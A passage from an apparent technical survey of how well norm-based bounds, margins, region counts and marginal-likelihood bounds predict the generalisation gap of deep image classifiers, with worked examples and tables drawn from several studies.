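The size of the scores depends strongly on the networks, and the pooled τ for distance even changes sign between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN, depth has an especially strong positive relation with distance, which outweighs the negative relations in the pool. Ψ is more consistent. It is negative for distance in every row, and positive but small for the inverse margin. (Nakai and colleagues average over all groups at once instead of giving each hyperparameter equal weight, so their Ψ is not exactly comparable.)

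The margin also has a low Ψ on ordinary images when networks train for a fixed number of passes, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Matching the training loss is therefore not the main reason for the margin's poor results.

All these studies used convolutional networks to classify small images. Jiang and colleagues left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of the images, because it often prevented networks from reaching the target loss. The scores could differ for networks trained in the usual way.

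### Using the distance in reverse

A consistently negative correlation can be as useful for prediction as a positive one. If networks that moved farther have smaller gaps, we can reverse the ranking by distance. For Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, this gives a Ψ of 0.341, slightly higher than the path norm's. Reversing the ranking by spectral complexity gives 0.434.

Jiang and colleagues make a similar point with mutual information, which ignores the direction of a relationship. Suppose we know which of two networks has the larger measure. Mutual information is how much this reduces our uncertainty about which has the larger gap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They also calculate how much each measure reduces the uncertainty that remains when we already know certain hyperparameters of both networks.

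| Measure | No hyperparameters known | Depths known |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance | 0.050 | 0.156 |
| Spectral complexity | 0.219 | 0.081 |
| Path norm | 0.103 | 0.032 |

Much of the information in spectral complexity and the path norm is about depth, which is already known when comparing the networks. Distance becomes three times as informative once we know the depths, because its positive relation to the gap across depths no longer cancels the negative relations. As a stricter test of what each measure adds to the hyperparameters, Jiang and colleagues took the lowest value of its information about the gap over all choices of one or two known hyperparameters. This was 0.013 for distance, 0.036 for spectral complexity, 0.024 for the path norm and 0.005 for the inverse margin, compared with 0.054 for the best sharpness measure.

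So the distance is related to the gap in these networks, and among networks of the same depth, the one that moved farthest would often have been a good choice. When only depth differs, however, predicting a smaller gap for the network that moved farther gets about 76% of pairs wrong. For the whole SVHN pool, this rule is worse than guessing. Anyone who wants to use the distance to choose a network has to measure the gaps of similar networks on held-out data to find out whether a larger distance goes with a smaller or a larger gap.

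A reversed ranking also cannot support the theory that motivated the measure, because a bound that grows with distance does not explain why networks that moved farther generalise better. Similarly, Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the weight norm of a linear maximum-margin classifier can predict its error without causing it, because rescaling the weights does not change the classifier's predictions.

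## How norms and norm-based bounds grow with the training set

The margin bound for a linear model, of order R‖w‖/(γ√n), falls as the number of training examples n grows, provided ‖w‖/γ stays about the same. In similar bounds for deep networks, the norms can grow with n, sometimes so fast that the bound rises while test error falls.

### Building a bound for a deep network

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replace ‖w‖ with the normaliser from earlier sections, here called the spectral complexity. For a ReLU network with L layers it is

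S(W) = s₁s₂···s_L × ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + ··· + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. The number bᵢ compares the layer with a reference matrix fixed before training, often zero. For each unit, take the length of the difference between its incoming weights and the reference ones, then add up these lengths. If the inputs have a typical length B, then with high probability

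test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + a term of order B·S(W)/(γ√n),

apart from logarithms and a small term for bad luck in the draw.

The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on how much the network can stretch the difference between two inputs, because each layer stretches it by at most sᵢ and the ReLUs never stretch it. The second factor measures how widely each layer's weights are spread across its units. If the reference matrix is zero, bᵢ/sᵢ is 1 when only one unit has nonzero weights, and h when the layer is an identity matrix of width h.

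The product appears because the proof, like the linear one described earlier, counts networks with rounded weights. Rounding layer i changes its output slightly, and the later layers can magnify this change by up to the product of their spectral norms. If that product is large, the rounding has to be finer, which leaves more networks to count.

The three-class network used earlier, with W₁ = diag(1, 1), shows the size of these numbers. Its hidden outputs are never negative, so we can insert a second identity layer without changing the function it computes.

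| Network | Product of spectral norms | Second factor | S(W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two layers | 5.83 | 5.80 | 33.8 |
| Identity layer added, zero reference | 5.83 | 10.56 | 61.6 |
| Identity layer added, identity as its reference | 5.83 | 5.80 | 33.8 |

The extra layer doesn't change the function the network computes, but it nearly doubles the bound unless the reference matrix for that layer is the identity. Bartlett and colleagues recommend using the identity as the reference for ResNets, whose skip connections make each block close to an identity.

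The training inputs have a typical length of 2 and the smallest margin is 1, so even with a constant of 1, the bound is about 67.6/√n. It would fall below 1 at about 4,600 examples and below 0.05 at about 1.8 million.

Greater depth makes S(W) much larger when the spectral norms exceed 1. If every layer has spectral norm 2 and bᵢ/sᵢ = 2, then S(W) = 2^L × 2 × L^(3/2), which is 23 for two layers, 716 for five and about 65,000 for ten. The margin need not grow nearly as much, because the signal is amplified by the full product of the spectral norms only if it lies along the most strongly stretched direction in every layer.

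However, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound without the norms, with only γ in the denominator, would be invalid because γ depends on the scale of the outputs.

Bartlett and colleagues tested their normaliser on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained by SGD without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms rose along with the generalisation gap but kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The normalised margins also separated true labels from random ones on CIFAR-10. But the normalised margins for CIFAR-100 looked about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network can generalise from CIFAR-100 and not from random labels.

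### Bounds that rise while test error falls

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how norms and bounds change as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. This fixes the margin, so any growth in a bound has to come from the norms.

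Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Bartlett and colleagues' bound and a similar one from 2018 both rose roughly as n^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as much data reduces test error to 30% of its former value, but at least triples the distance and makes the bounds more than six times as large.

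These exponents depend on the setting.

| Network and training | Power of n for test error | Power of n for the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batch size 1 | −0.43 | 0.68 |
| Depth 5, batch size 32 | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.35 | −0.07 |

With larger batches or a shallow network, the bounds fell, but more slowly than the error. Changing the width to 128 or 2,000 units made the bounds rise even faster than in the first row. The median margin grew only as n^0.2, so using it for γ did not fix the bounds. Under the squared loss, the distance still grew as n^0.35, so the growth was not specific to the cross-entropy.

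Noise in the training steps is a likely cause of this growth. Networks that started from the same weights but saw the same images in a different order ended up farther apart as the training set grew. So did networks trained on different samples, yet every network on the straight line between two of these had the same test error. The weights seem to drift through a region where all solutions are equally good, and more steps move them farther.

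The bounds can also rank networks in the wrong order when n is fixed, which their growth with n alone does not imply. Nagarajan and Kolter varied the batch size with n fixed at 16,384. Smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

### Good classifiers that fail on mirrored data

Nagarajan and Kolter's second argument is against uniform convergence, the method of proof that margin bounds generally rely on. Such a proof chooses a set of classifiers and bounds the largest difference between training and test error for any of them. A smaller set gives a tighter bound, and limiting the norm is one way to make the set smaller. Nagarajan and Kolter shrank the set as far as possible, keeping only the classifiers that training actually produces from typical datasets, and found cases where the bound was still too loose to be useful.

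The simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has D independent noise coordinates, normally distributed with variance 32/D. One gradient step from zero gives the weights w = y₁x₁ + ··· + yₙxₙ. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the margins are roughly as follows.

| Example | From the signal | From its own noise | Typical margin |
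|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise from the other examples adds a random amount with standard deviation of about 1. The classifier therefore misclassifies only about 0.004% of new examples, but it misclassifies every example in the mirrored dataset, where the noise in each training input has the opposite sign.

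The mirrored dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform-convergence proof may exclude a small share of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If it excludes at most a quarter of them, then for at least half of all datasets, both the dataset and its mirror image remain. The proof must therefore cover a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every example wrong in one of the remaining datasets, so it cannot guarantee a gap much below 100 percentage points.

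The norm has the same problem. Here ‖w‖ is about 6√n, the inputs have length 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the linear margin bound is about 0.94 times its constant however many examples there are.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units behaved similarly in an experiment where the two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points because its decision boundary bulged around the training data. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many tiny fluctuations of this kind.

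The argument assumes a two-sided bound, which also limits how far training error can exceed test error. Existing techniques give bounds of this kind, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, have the same weakness. They leave open whether uniform convergence could work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Real images may not behave like either constructed dataset, so the result rules out uniform convergence as a general explanation but does not prove that every such bound fails in practice.

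### Why no measure can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a broader limit that does not depend on uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They call a setting overparameterised if no algorithm could learn all the possible tasks from the available examples. They show that no bound can be uniformly tight in an overparameterised setting if it uses only the training set and the trained classifier.

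Suppose there are 1,000 images in two classes, and a network can represent any labelling of them. The training set contains 500 of the images, and test images come from all 1,000. A trained network fits the 500 perfectly. We can imagine two histories for it:

- The algorithm happened to favour the correct labelling, so the test error is zero.
- The algorithm's labels for the other 500 images have nothing to do with the truth. Half of them are wrong, so the test error is 25%.

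The training set and the network can be identical in both cases, so any measure computed from them has the same value. The best single estimate is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 points in both. Gastpar and colleagues prove that when the training set is at most half as large as the number of inputs the network can label in every possible way, any such measure is off by about this much at least half the time in one of the two cases.

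Letting a measure depend on the algorithm that produced the network helps only partly. An algorithm that learns some tasks well must favour them, and some other tasks produce very similar training sets. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with linear functions modulo 11, which have 11 possible labels. Two different functions disagree on 10 of every 11 inputs, so an algorithm's test error is either zero or 91%. For algorithms with a suitable preference among these functions, no measure can estimate the test error to within 45 percentage points more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two values.

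Gastpar and colleagues say their first theorem covers bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, but they acknowledge that this is debatable. For instance, the Frobenius distance uses the initial weights, which are arguably part of the algorithm. They recommend that researchers who propose a new bound state the data distributions for which it is tight, or its assumptions about the algorithm.

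The theorems allow for a great many labellings, whereas someone choosing between image classifiers cares about one kind of task. The theorems therefore do not rule out a measure that predicts the gap well for networks trained by SGD on photographs, even if it gives no guarantee. Dziugaite and colleagues note that an accurate predictor of the gap may be useless in a bound. A valid bound can also rank networks badly, as spectral complexity did when Jiang and colleagues varied the hyperparameters.

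### Which norm grows in linear regression

Norms can grow with n even in linear regression, and whether they do depends on which norm we measure and which one training minimises. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓᵣ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, worked this out for models with more weights than examples and normally distributed inputs. They use the family of norms

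‖w‖ᵣ = ( |w₁|ʳ + |w₂|ʳ + ··· )^(1/r),

where r = 2 gives the ordinary length and r = 1 the sum of absolute weights. Of all the weights that fit the data exactly, suppose training picks those with the smallest ‖w‖ₚ, for some p between 1 and 2. We then measure ‖w‖ᵣ, where r is between 1 and p.

There are two phases. With few examples, the many irrelevant weights jointly dominate the solution, and the norms grow roughly as √n. The correlation of a relevant input with the target grows in proportion to n, but that of an irrelevant one only as √n, so the relevant weights eventually take over. From then on, ‖w‖ᵣ levels off if r is greater than 2(p − 1). Otherwise it keeps growing as

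n^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1))).

Zhang and Louis's experiments used 50,000 weights. When only one of them matters, the phase change occurs where the two effects balance, at about 50,000^(2(p − 1)/p) examples, ignoring constants.

| Norm that training minimises | Change of phase, examples | ‖w‖₁.₁ afterwards | ‖w‖ₚ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.1 | 7 | levels off | levels off |
| p = 1.5 | 1,400 | levels off | levels off |
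| p = 1.9 | 28,000 | grows as n^0.35 | levels off |

In the last row, two norms of the same weights behave differently as n grows, so they cannot both track the test error. In the experiments with p = 1.9, the solution stayed in the first phase throughout, and its norms kept rising while its test error fell.

Gradient descent on a linear model corresponds to p = 2, but other models can correspond to other values. Zhang and Louis also trained diagonal linear networks, in which each effective weight is a product of trained weights. Small initial weights make training behave as if p were near 1, and large ones as if it were near 2. When they matched the initial scale to p, the norms followed the same pattern as before.

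The learning rate mattered too, but only when the labels were noisy. With the noisiest labels and a learning rate of 0.1, ‖w‖₁.₁ rose over the whole range of training set sizes. At 0.001, it rose and then fell towards a plateau. Zhang and Louis suggest that large noisy steps effectively increase p. Something similar may explain the optimiser-dependent curves they found in deep networks, but the theory covers only squared loss, exact fits and uncorrelated inputs.

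### Learning curves plotted against spectral complexity

If the hyperparameters stay fixed, the norm can grow regularly enough to use for prediction. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, trained a simple convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used Adam or its variant AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, without weight decay, and varied only the size of the training set. Throughout training, they recorded the test error and the spectral complexity S.

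Plotted against training time, the curves for different training set sizes did not coincide. Plotted against S, their early parts fell on one curve,

test error = k₁S^(−a) + q₁.

Each network followed this curve until its data ran out, and then its error levelled off or rose. The value of S with the lowest test error increased with the training set size n as k₂n^b + q₂. If the constants q₁ and q₂ are small enough to ignore, the lowest error should fall as n^(−ab). The table compares this prediction with a direct fit for five of the nine combinations.

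| Network and data | a | b | Predicted exponent, ab | Measured exponent | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 18.4 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Transformer, MNIST | 0.14 | 3.41 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

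D'Amico and colleagues regard all nine predictions as compatible with the measurements. The overall agreement is good, but "compatible" is slightly generous for the last row, where the difference is more than twice the uncertainty. Four other norms gave similar-looking curves, but their predicted exponents did not match the measured ones.

Until a network reaches its best point, a larger spectral complexity goes with a lower test error, which is the opposite of what a margin bound suggests. Networks trained on more data reach a larger complexity and a lower error. This fits Nagarajan and Kolter's observations. In eight of the nine combinations, b was above 1, so dividing by √n would not stop the bound from rising unless the margins also grew.

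D'Amico and colleagues explain the curves with a linear classifier that learns from labels produced by another linear classifier. As the norm of its weights grows, its direction passes close to the best solution for each norm. When the norm is very small, the weights point in the direction of the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. At an intermediate norm, the classifier is about as accurate as the data allow, and at infinite norm it is the maximum-margin separator, which is slightly less accurate. The norm therefore indicates how far learning has progressed, although for deep networks this explanation is still an analogy.

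The relation between S and error depends on the training settings. Replacing Adam with SGD in the convolutional network changed a and b, although their product stayed about the same. Weight decay also changed them, and for a ResNet with weight decay of 10⁻⁶ the prediction failed, giving 0.27 when the measured value was 0.53. The same value of S can therefore go with a low error under one optimiser and a higher error under another, which is why these results are compatible with the poor rankings in Jiang and colleagues' study.

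### A path norm measured from the starting point

Better norms can also make the bounds much tighter, at least for networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path norm with distance from initialisation. For a network with one output, their measure is

κ = |v₁|·‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + ··· + |vₘ|·‖wₘ − wₘ⁰‖,

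where wⱼ holds the weights into hidden unit j, wⱼ⁰ their initial values, and vⱼ is the weight out of the unit. Movement counts only as far as it can affect the output.

With one output, κ is at most the Frobenius distance moved by the hidden layer times the norm of the output weights, and it can be much smaller. Suppose 10,000 hidden units each have an outgoing weight of 0.01, and only one unit's incoming weights move, by a distance of 5. The product of norms is 5 × 1 = 5, but κ is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. For inputs of fixed length, the bound on the gap is the sum of a term that grows with κ/√n and a term for the output weights acting on the initial hidden units.

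Lei and Xie tested the bound on two binary classification tasks, separating the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST and aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. Their widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 268 million weights, but was trained on only 13,007 images. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width and barely changed with width. None of the earlier bounds they computed stayed below 1 in every setting.

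This is real but modest progress on guarantees. Guessing gives an error of about 50% on these tasks, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 does not guarantee that a network beats guessing. The networks also trained at a low learning rate for at most 20 or 50 passes over the data, which probably kept them close to their initial weights. Lei and Xie compared the sizes of different bounds but did not test how well the bounds rank networks by generalisation gap.

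Rescaling still changes κ because the initial weights stay fixed. In the scalar network from earlier, which starts at (1, 1), κ is 2 for the final weights (2, 2) and 3 for the equivalent weights (4, 1). At (400, 0.01), the Frobenius distance is about 399, but κ is only 3.99. Rescaling further in this direction never raises κ above 4, the ordinary path norm of this function.

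## Measures computed from the network's decisions instead of its weights

Most of the measures so far use the weights or the raw outputs, and both can change without changing any predicted label. Rescaling the weights, swapping hidden units, multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number and scaling up weights that feed into a normalisation layer all leave the labels unchanged. A measure that depends only on predicted labels avoids this problem because it has the same value for any two networks that label every input the same way.

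### The input margin

The input margin of a correctly classified example is its distance to the nearest point with a different predicted label. For non-negative inputs, the three-class network used earlier has outputs 4x₁ for "cat", 4x₂ for "dog" and 3x₁ + 3x₂ for "ship", so cat and ship tie on the line x₁ = 3x₂. The training cat at (3, 0) has an input margin of 0.95, its distance to the nearest point on that line, (2.7, 0.9). The dog and the ship have input margins of 0.32 and 0.63. Doubling W₂ doubles all three output margins but doesn't move the lines where classes tie, so the input margins stay the same.

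The calculation is this easy only because the network is linear over the whole relevant area. A ReLU network is linear only where the same hidden units stay active. With 100 hidden units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, and each can have its own piece of the boundary. Li and colleagues note that computing the exact distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. They add that even a good approximation is hard to find.

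Mouton used two approximations. The simpler one is the fraction given earlier for hidden-layer margins, which treats the network as linear around the example. The slower one moves the input according to this estimate, recalculates it, and repeats until two classes have equal scores. It is a modified version of DeepFool, an algorithm for finding small changes to an image that fool a classifier.

On the competition networks described earlier, the average τ between input margin and test accuracy was only 0.24 with the simple estimate and 0.19 with the most careful version of the slower estimate. Imprecise measurement is therefore not the main reason the input margin predicts test accuracy poorly. With the simple estimate, τ was 0.68 for the networks trained on SVHN, but 0.03 for a set trained on CIFAR-10 and −0.14 for a set trained on photographs of flowers.

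No single hyperparameter explains these failures. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, τ was 0.58 in a set trained on CINIC-10 and −0.63 in the flower set. Among networks that differed only in dropout, τ was 0.93 for SVHN and −0.50 for CIFAR-10 networks trained with data augmentation.

### Wrong labels and random pixels

Mouton also examined how noise in the training data affects the input margin, using groups of networks that differed only in width. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer, and the CIFAR-10 networks were small and convolutional. Nearly all fitted their training data completely. In one version, 20% of the MNIST training images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images had wrong labels. In another, the same shares of images were replaced with random pixels but kept their original labels.

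Within each group, wider networks had larger input margins and made fewer errors on held-out images. The margin therefore predicted held-out error well when only width varied.

Wrong labels reduced the margins of even the correctly labelled images at every width, and raised the error on held-out images. The random-pixel images had small margins themselves, but in wide networks they hardly affected the margins of the ordinary images. On MNIST they hardly affected the held-out error either.

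An average over the training set mixes these effects. If 80% of the images are ordinary and have a margin of 2, and the other 20% are random pixels and have a margin of 0.5, the mean margin is 1.7. This is 15% lower than without the random images, although the network may generalise just as well.

Part of the effect of wrong labels is geometric, because a handwritten 3 labelled 8 lies among correctly labelled 3s and the boundary has to pass between them. So the margin can be no larger than the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. But the measured margins were only about a tenth of this limit, and differences in the limit explained only 17% of the variation in margin in an MNIST network and 11% in a CIFAR-10 network.

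The limit explains even less about the random-pixel images in MNIST, which were far from all other images but still had small margins. Mouton suggests that once a network has fitted such an isolated image, training has little effect on the image's distance from the boundary. This is speculation, and it remains unclear why some images have much smaller margins than others.

### Margins in the directions that images vary

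An input margin can be small because of changes that never occur in real data. For example, the border pixels of MNIST images are always black. Brightening them might change the predicted label, but no test image differs from the training images in that way.

Suppose every input has x₂ = 0. One classifier predicts the sign of x₁, and another predicts the sign of x₁ + 3x₂. They agree on every input that can occur, so they generalise equally well. But at (2, 0), the first has an input margin of 2 and the second has one of 0.63, because its boundary is closer in the direction of x₂.

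Mouton's constrained margin therefore searches for the boundary only in the directions in which the training images vary most. These directions come from principal component analysis, which finds the direction with the most variance, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Each image contains 784 or 3,072 numbers, but an automatic rule kept only three to eight directions. In the two-classifier example, the only direction kept is x₁, and both constrained margins are 2.

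The table gives τ between the mean margin and test accuracy for each set of competition networks, using the slower method.

| Training data | Input margin | Margin at first hidden layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| SVHN | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| CINIC-10, first set | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| CINIC-10, second set | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flowers | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
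| Pets | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Overfitting to the benchmark is unlikely to explain this large improvement. Mouton developed the method on the first four sets only, and its average τ was 0.64 on those sets and 0.68 on the other four. On the competition's own score, the method averaged 27.2 on the last four sets, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 24.2.

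The choice of directions also matters, as the explanation predicts. In the first CIFAR-10 set and the flower set, Mouton searched along ten directions at a time. The ten with the most variance gave much better rankings than ten random ones, and in the CIFAR-10 set some of the low-variance directions gave a negative τ. As Mouton added more directions to the search, τ fell back to its value for the ordinary input margin.

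The constrained margin did worse than the ordinary input margin on the second CINIC-10 set. In the first CIFAR-10 set, the same constrained margin corresponded to different test accuracies in networks with two and six convolutional layers. When only weight decay varied, its τ was 1.00 in the flower set but −0.13 in the first CINIC-10 set. The method also assumes that the directions with the most variance are the ones that matter for the labels, which may not be true of every dataset.

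### Counting regions between training images

Region count is the number of pieces the decision boundary cuts the input space into, so computing it doesn't require a search for the nearest boundary. Somepalli and colleagues used the idea in 2022 to study how decision boundaries change as networks get wider. Li and colleagues generalised the idea and compared region count with the generalisation gap.

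Two points in a set U of inputs are connected if a continuous path inside U joins them and the network predicts the same label everywhere along it. A region is a largest possible set of connected points, and the region count of U is the number of such regions. Counting regions in the whole input space is impractical, so Li and colleagues usually took U to be the line segment between two random training images and averaged the count over many pairs.

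In the three-class network, the segment from the training cat to the training dog consists of the points (3 − 3t, t), where t runs from 0 to 1. The outputs for cat, dog and ship are 12 − 12t, 4t and 9 − 6t. Cat is largest until t = 0.5, then ship until t = 0.9, then dog. On a grid of 200 evenly spaced points, the network labels the first 100 cat, the next 80 ship and the last 20 dog. The label changes twice, so the segment has three regions. The segments from cat to ship and from dog to ship have two regions each, so the average over the three pairs is 2.33.

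If the labels along a segment were cat, ship and cat, the count would also be 3, even if a path of points labelled cat connected the two cat regions outside the segment. Region count therefore depends on the set U as well as on the network.

Li and colleagues used 200 grid points per segment and 100 segments per network. In a check on one setup, the average region count was 2.78, and a finer grid did not change it. The number of segments mattered more, with ten segments giving 2.24 and 500 giving 2.79. A network that fits ten equally common classes must have an average count of at least about 1.9, because nine in ten pairs have different labels and so need at least two regions.

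Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between region count and the generalisation gap for each of three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 (ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18), and 0.93 when they pooled all three. The table gives the range of correlations over nine architectures when they changed one part of the experiment at a time.

| Experiment | Lowest and highest correlation |
|---|---|
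| CIFAR-10 with SGD, line segments | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| Adam instead of SGD | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| Adagrad instead of SGD | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Regions in two to five dimensions instead of one | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Lines from a training image in a random direction | 0.78 to 0.99 |

### How far the region-count results reach

These correlations are much higher than those for any norm or output margin in the earlier comparisons, but the test was narrower, because Li and colleagues in effect varied only the learning rate and batch size within each architecture. A higher learning rate and a smaller batch both reduced the region count and the gap. If the two settings change networks in much the same way, any quantity that responds steadily to that change will correlate strongly with the gap. Still, d(W) and γ failed over the same settings, so a strong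 correlation was not guaranteed.

Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why a higher learning rate reduces the count. They consider a network with one layer of ReLU units, fixed output weights and two classes. Along a line segment, its output can change sign repeatedly only if hidden units switch on or off. This limits the region count to the number of units active at one end, plus the number active at the other, plus 2. More active units also mean a sharper loss, and gradient descent at the edge of stability keeps the sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The average count is therefore at most about

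4N/(r²η) + 2,

where N is the number of training examples and r is the smallest length of any input. With 50,000 examples, inputs of length 30 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is about 2,200 regions, while measured counts for ResNet18 are around 3. The formula gives a reason to expect fewer regions at higher learning rates, but it is far too loose to predict the number.

The position of the lines affects the count much more than it affects the ranking of the networks. When Li and colleagues extended each segment to seven times its length, the average count for ResNet18 rose from 3.56 to 6.39, but the correlation fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. Segments between test images worked about as well as segments between training images, with correlations of at least 0.89 for every architecture. Random directions were less reliable for some architectures, such as VGG19, where the correlation was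 0.78.

Points in the middle of a segment are blends of two images, which do not occur in the test set. Mixup, a form of data augmentation that trains the network on such blends, reduced both the region count and the generalisation gap. Random crops and flips shifted the relationship between the two, so that networks trained with them had better test performance than networks with similar counts trained without them. The correlation stayed high within each kind of training, but the same count can correspond to different gaps under different kinds of training.

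The relationship also changes during training. The table gives averages over all the ResNet18 settings.

| Passes over the data | Correlation | Gap (percentage points) | Region count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.53 | 11.2 | 3.14 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 18.2 | 3.10 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 30.4 | 3.25 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 31.6 | 3.26 |

Between 20 and 80 passes through the training data, the average region count rose by less than 3% while the generalisation gap more than doubled. Early in training, a network can have a small gap because it still makes many mistakes on the training images. Region count is therefore useful for comparing networks that have finished training, but it could mislead someone comparing networks at different stages.

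Average counts also ranged from about 2 to 20 across the nine architectures, and the pooled correlation of 0.93 covers only three of them. All these results come from the paper that proposed the measure in this form. A harder test would vary depth, width and dropout within one pool of networks, as Jiang and colleagues did, and compute Ψ for region count and the other measures.

### The probability that random weights fit the data

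A different approach uses the probability P that a network labels all n training examples correctly when all its weights are drawn at random. Statisticians call P the marginal likelihood, and it does not depend on the trained weights. P is tiny for any realistic dataset, but it is much larger for some datasets than for others.

Valle-Pérez and Louis derived a PAC-Bayes bound from P in 2020, and Zhang and Louis later compared it with measures computed from trained weights. It applies to two classes. Imagine drawing random networks until one fits all the training data, and let ε be the test error of that network. Then, except with small probabilities δ (for an unlucky training set) and δ′ (for an unlucky draw of the network),

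−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/δ′) ) / (n − 1).

The main idea of the proof is that networks with high test error rarely fit the data by chance, because a network with test error ε labels all n independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If P is much larger than (1 − ε)ⁿ, most of the random networks that fit the data must have a test error below ε. Setting P equal to (1 − ε)ⁿ gives −ln(1 − ε) = ln(1/P)/n, which is the bound without its smaller terms.

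For 10,000 examples, with δ and δ′ both 0.05, the bound works out as follows.

| Probability that random weights fit the data | Bound on test error |
|---|---|
| e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10% |
| e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 18% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (a coin toss for each label) | 50% |

Zhang and Louis approximate P with the Gaussian process described earlier for very wide networks, because no one could estimate such probabilities by sampling networks and counting how many fit.

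Rescaling the trained weights cannot affect P, because the calculation does not use them. P reflects how well the labels match the functions that the architecture tends to produce. Zhang and Louis tested this with ResNet-50 on three datasets, with the labels merged into two classes. The bound was lowest for MNIST, higher for Fashion-MNIST and highest for CIFAR-10, the same order as the test errors. It also tracked how quickly the error fell on each dataset as the training set grew. A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the norm of the trained weights had nearly the same value for all three datasets at each training set size, with both Adam and SGD.

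The bound also rose steadily with the share of wrong labels in Fashion-MNIST, unlike the path norm, whose direction depended on the learning rate.

The test with scrambled MNIST images, described earlier, also had a version that scrambled every image in the same order. The ranges in the table cover two optimisers and two stopping rules.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
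| Fully connected | normal | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | same scrambled order for all images | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | independent random orders | 49% to 50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | normal | 1.4% to 2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | same scrambled order for all images | 4.1% to 6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | independent random orders | 44% to 46% | 50.4% |

Reordering the pixels of every image in the same way changes neither the error nor the bound for a fully connected network, because the network does not use information about which pixels are neighbours. Both rise for a convolutional network because it does use that information. On the easier tasks the bound is several times larger than the error, so it is more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating the error.

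### Differences between optimisers

The marginal-likelihood bound depends only on the architecture and the training set, so changing the optimiser, learning rate, batch size or length of training does not affect it. It would therefore be the same for all 27 of Li and colleagues' ResNet18 settings on CIFAR-10, although their generalisation gaps differed.

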